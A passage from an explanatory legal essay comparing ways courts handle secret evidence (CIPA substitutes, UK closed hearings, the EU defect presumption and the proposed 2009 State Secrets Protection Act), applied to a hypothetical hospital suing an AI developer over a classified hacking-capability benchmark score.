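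If the substitute is inadequate and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss charges, decide an issue against the government or exclude a witness's testimony. In 1989, a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over the Iran-Contra affair, after the attorney general refused to let the defense use classified evidence. Substitutes can work even in very serious cases. At the 2006 sentencing trial of Zacarias Moussaoui, a member of al-Qaeda, jurors heard summaries of what captured terrorists had told interrogators.

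The ACLU thinks the government should bear the consequences of secrecy, because only then will it seriously consider whether a secret is worth keeping. Dondzik (2024), in *Balancing Judicial Deference Under the State Secrets Privilege*, finds that courts examine secrecy claims more closely under CIPA than in freedom of information or state secrets cases. He thinks courts should examine them as closely as they do under CIPA when a civil suit involves a fundamental liberty, such as a suit over torture. The argument for such close review would be weaker in a suit over broken scanners.

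A substitute, such as an agreed statement in place of the benchmark score, could solve much of the hospital's problem. But CIPA's penalty does not transfer easily to civil suits. Florence and Gerke explain that a prosecutor can always protect a secret by dropping the case, whereas in a civil suit the government is often the defendant and benefits when the case ends. In the hospital's suit, the government would be neither prosecutor nor defendant, so it might not care whether the hospital won. A judge who threatened to decide an issue against the developer would pressure the wrong party.

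When the records are the developer's own, the pressure to disclose would fall on the right party, the developer. If the developer says its transcripts are too dangerous to disclose, the judge can order a useful summary and let the hospital's expert check it against the originals. A developer that refuses both the summary and the check should lose the disputed point.

### Britain's closed hearings

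British courts can sometimes decide a civil case using evidence that one side never sees. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Al Rawi v Security Service* that judges could not adopt this procedure for an ordinary damages claim without Parliament's approval. Former Guantánamo detainees had sued the British government, alleging complicity in their mistreatment. Lord Kerr, one of the judges, warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead". Parliament then authorized the procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

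A judge can allow closed hearings if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if closed hearings would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. Any party can ask for them, but protecting a trade secret is not a good enough reason. The claimant and their lawyers leave the room, and a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, argues on the claimant's behalf.

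This procedure would let a judge use the hospital's benchmark score instead of excluding it. If the developer argued that the score showed its agent was poor at hacking, the judge could check whether it did. Checking is better than dismissing the suit because a defense might be true, as the court did in *White v. Raytheon*.

But after reading the secret material, the special advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the claimant. An advocate who did not know whether a score of 62 was alarming could not ask the hospital's AI expert without that permission. The hospital could also lose without learning why. Florence and Gerke also object that when judges decide cases on secret evidence, the verdict may reveal the secret. If the hospital had almost no public evidence and still won, anyone could guess that the score was high.

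Britain's system would also be hard to copy in the United States, where the Constitution generally guarantees a jury in federal damages suits if either side wants one. British civil cases rarely have juries. An American court would have to show the score to jurors without clearances, or find a way to keep the secret issue from them.

### Who should pay for a secret

Another approach is to make a party that withholds evidence lose the point that the evidence concerns. The EU does this by presuming a product is defective when its developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to. This is fair when a developer chooses to keep its own record secret, because it can avoid the penalty by handing over the record.

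Government secrets differ from an AI developer's own secrets. Florence and Gerke warn that if the defendant automatically lost whenever the state secrets privilege applied, plaintiffs could win without evidence and threaten to expose secrets unless someone paid them. They consider such a rule particularly unfair to a private defendant, which does not control the government's secrets.

However, the government's AI testing framework is voluntary, and a company that accepts a classified score knows it may be unable to discuss the score in court. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the companies had accepted a similar risk by signing a secret contract. By that logic, there is a stronger case for making the developer bear the loss than the hospital, which never agreed to the risk. But developers might then stop volunteering for government tests.

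Florence and Gerke suggest that Congress could instead compensate people who cannot get justice because of the privilege. That would pay to replace the hospital's scanners without punishing a developer that might be innocent. But it would not make the next developer more careful, and someone would still have to decide, without the missing evidence, how strong the hospital's claim was.

### The State Secrets Protection Act

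In 2008, Senators Edward Kennedy, Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter proposed a bill that combined several of these procedures. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 8, and the attorney general, Michael Mukasey, threatened a presidential veto. Leahy introduced it again as the U.S. Senate's *State Secrets Protection Act* (2009). The House had its own version. LegiScan's *State Secrets Protection Act* page lists another House attempt in the 2015–2016 Congress, but no version has become law.

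| Issue | Current practice | 2009 Senate bill | Opponents' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much danger must the government show? | A reasonable danger | That disclosure is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Judges could release secrets whose danger is hard to prove |
| Must the judge read the evidence? | No | Yes, or an adequate sample | Some secrets are too sensitive to show even to a judge |
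| How much weight does the government's view get? | Often "utmost deference" | "Substantial weight", but its experts count the same as any others | This is not really deference |
| When can secrets end a case? | When the plaintiff can't prove its claim, the defendant can't defend itself, or a trial is too risky | Only after the judge reviews the evidence, finds no adequate substitute possible, and finds that a valid defense would suffer | Judges would waste time on hopeless suits and could not immediately dismiss one over a spy's secret contract |
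| Can the plaintiff's lawyers take part? | Rarely | Yes, and the court can require clearances | They would learn secrets even if the privilege applied |

Most of these objections come from the eight senators who opposed the 2008 bill. They also argued that it was unnecessary, because judges could already inspect evidence and appoint experts, as *Hepting* showed. Grossman argued that judges were not automatically accepting the government's claims. By his count of published opinions, courts gave the government what it wanted 83% of the time under Bill Clinton and 60% under George W. Bush. The drop might mean that judges had become stricter or that the claims had become weaker. Either way, a judge's power to inspect evidence and appoint experts does little for a plaintiff if the judge decides not to use it.

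Opponents had a stronger argument that judges need flexibility. A judge can sometimes tell from the complaint that a case is about a secret spy contract, and would then gain nothing by reading every document. The rule against dismissal makes more sense for the hospital's suit, where most of the evidence has nothing to do with the government.

They also disagreed with the bill's supporters about the Constitution. Grossman thought the House version, which gave officials no deference, would unlawfully transfer the president's authority over secrets to judges. Florence and Gerke, who had advised the Senate committee on its bill, had answered a similar argument from the Bush administration in 2008. They wrote that the Constitution lets Congress make rules of evidence for the federal courts, and cited a 1988 opinion in which the Supreme Court said judges traditionally defer on national security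 "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The Court has not settled how far Congress can go.

Grossman's practical worry was that the government would settle weak cases to protect its secrets, and that activists could use lawsuits to shut down intelligence programs. That worry is reasonable for suits against the CIA, but less so when a hospital sues to make an AI company pay for its scanners. The government would owe no damages in the hospital's case, and no intelligence program would have to close if the company lost.

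The 2009 bill would have given the hospital limited help. The judge would have had to examine the benchmark score, or a sample if there were too many documents, before upholding the government's claim. If the score was a state secret, it would have stayed out of the case, but the judge would have ordered the government to provide a substitute if an adequate one was possible. A government that refused that order would have lost the disputed point only in suits against the United States or its officials.

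However, officials' refusal to write a substitute for the secret evidence should not end the hospital's suit, because the judge could dismiss it on secrecy grounds only if an adequate substitute was impossible. The developer would also have to show that it had a valid defense, not just that a secret might contain one.

The bill would cover only the government's privilege. According to a 2009 summary by the Congressional Research Service, the bill would require the attorney general to report each use of the privilege to Congress within 30 days, so legislators could notice if officials began protecting AI companies from lawsuits. A developer that wanted to keep its own test results secret would still have to rely on the ordinary rules.
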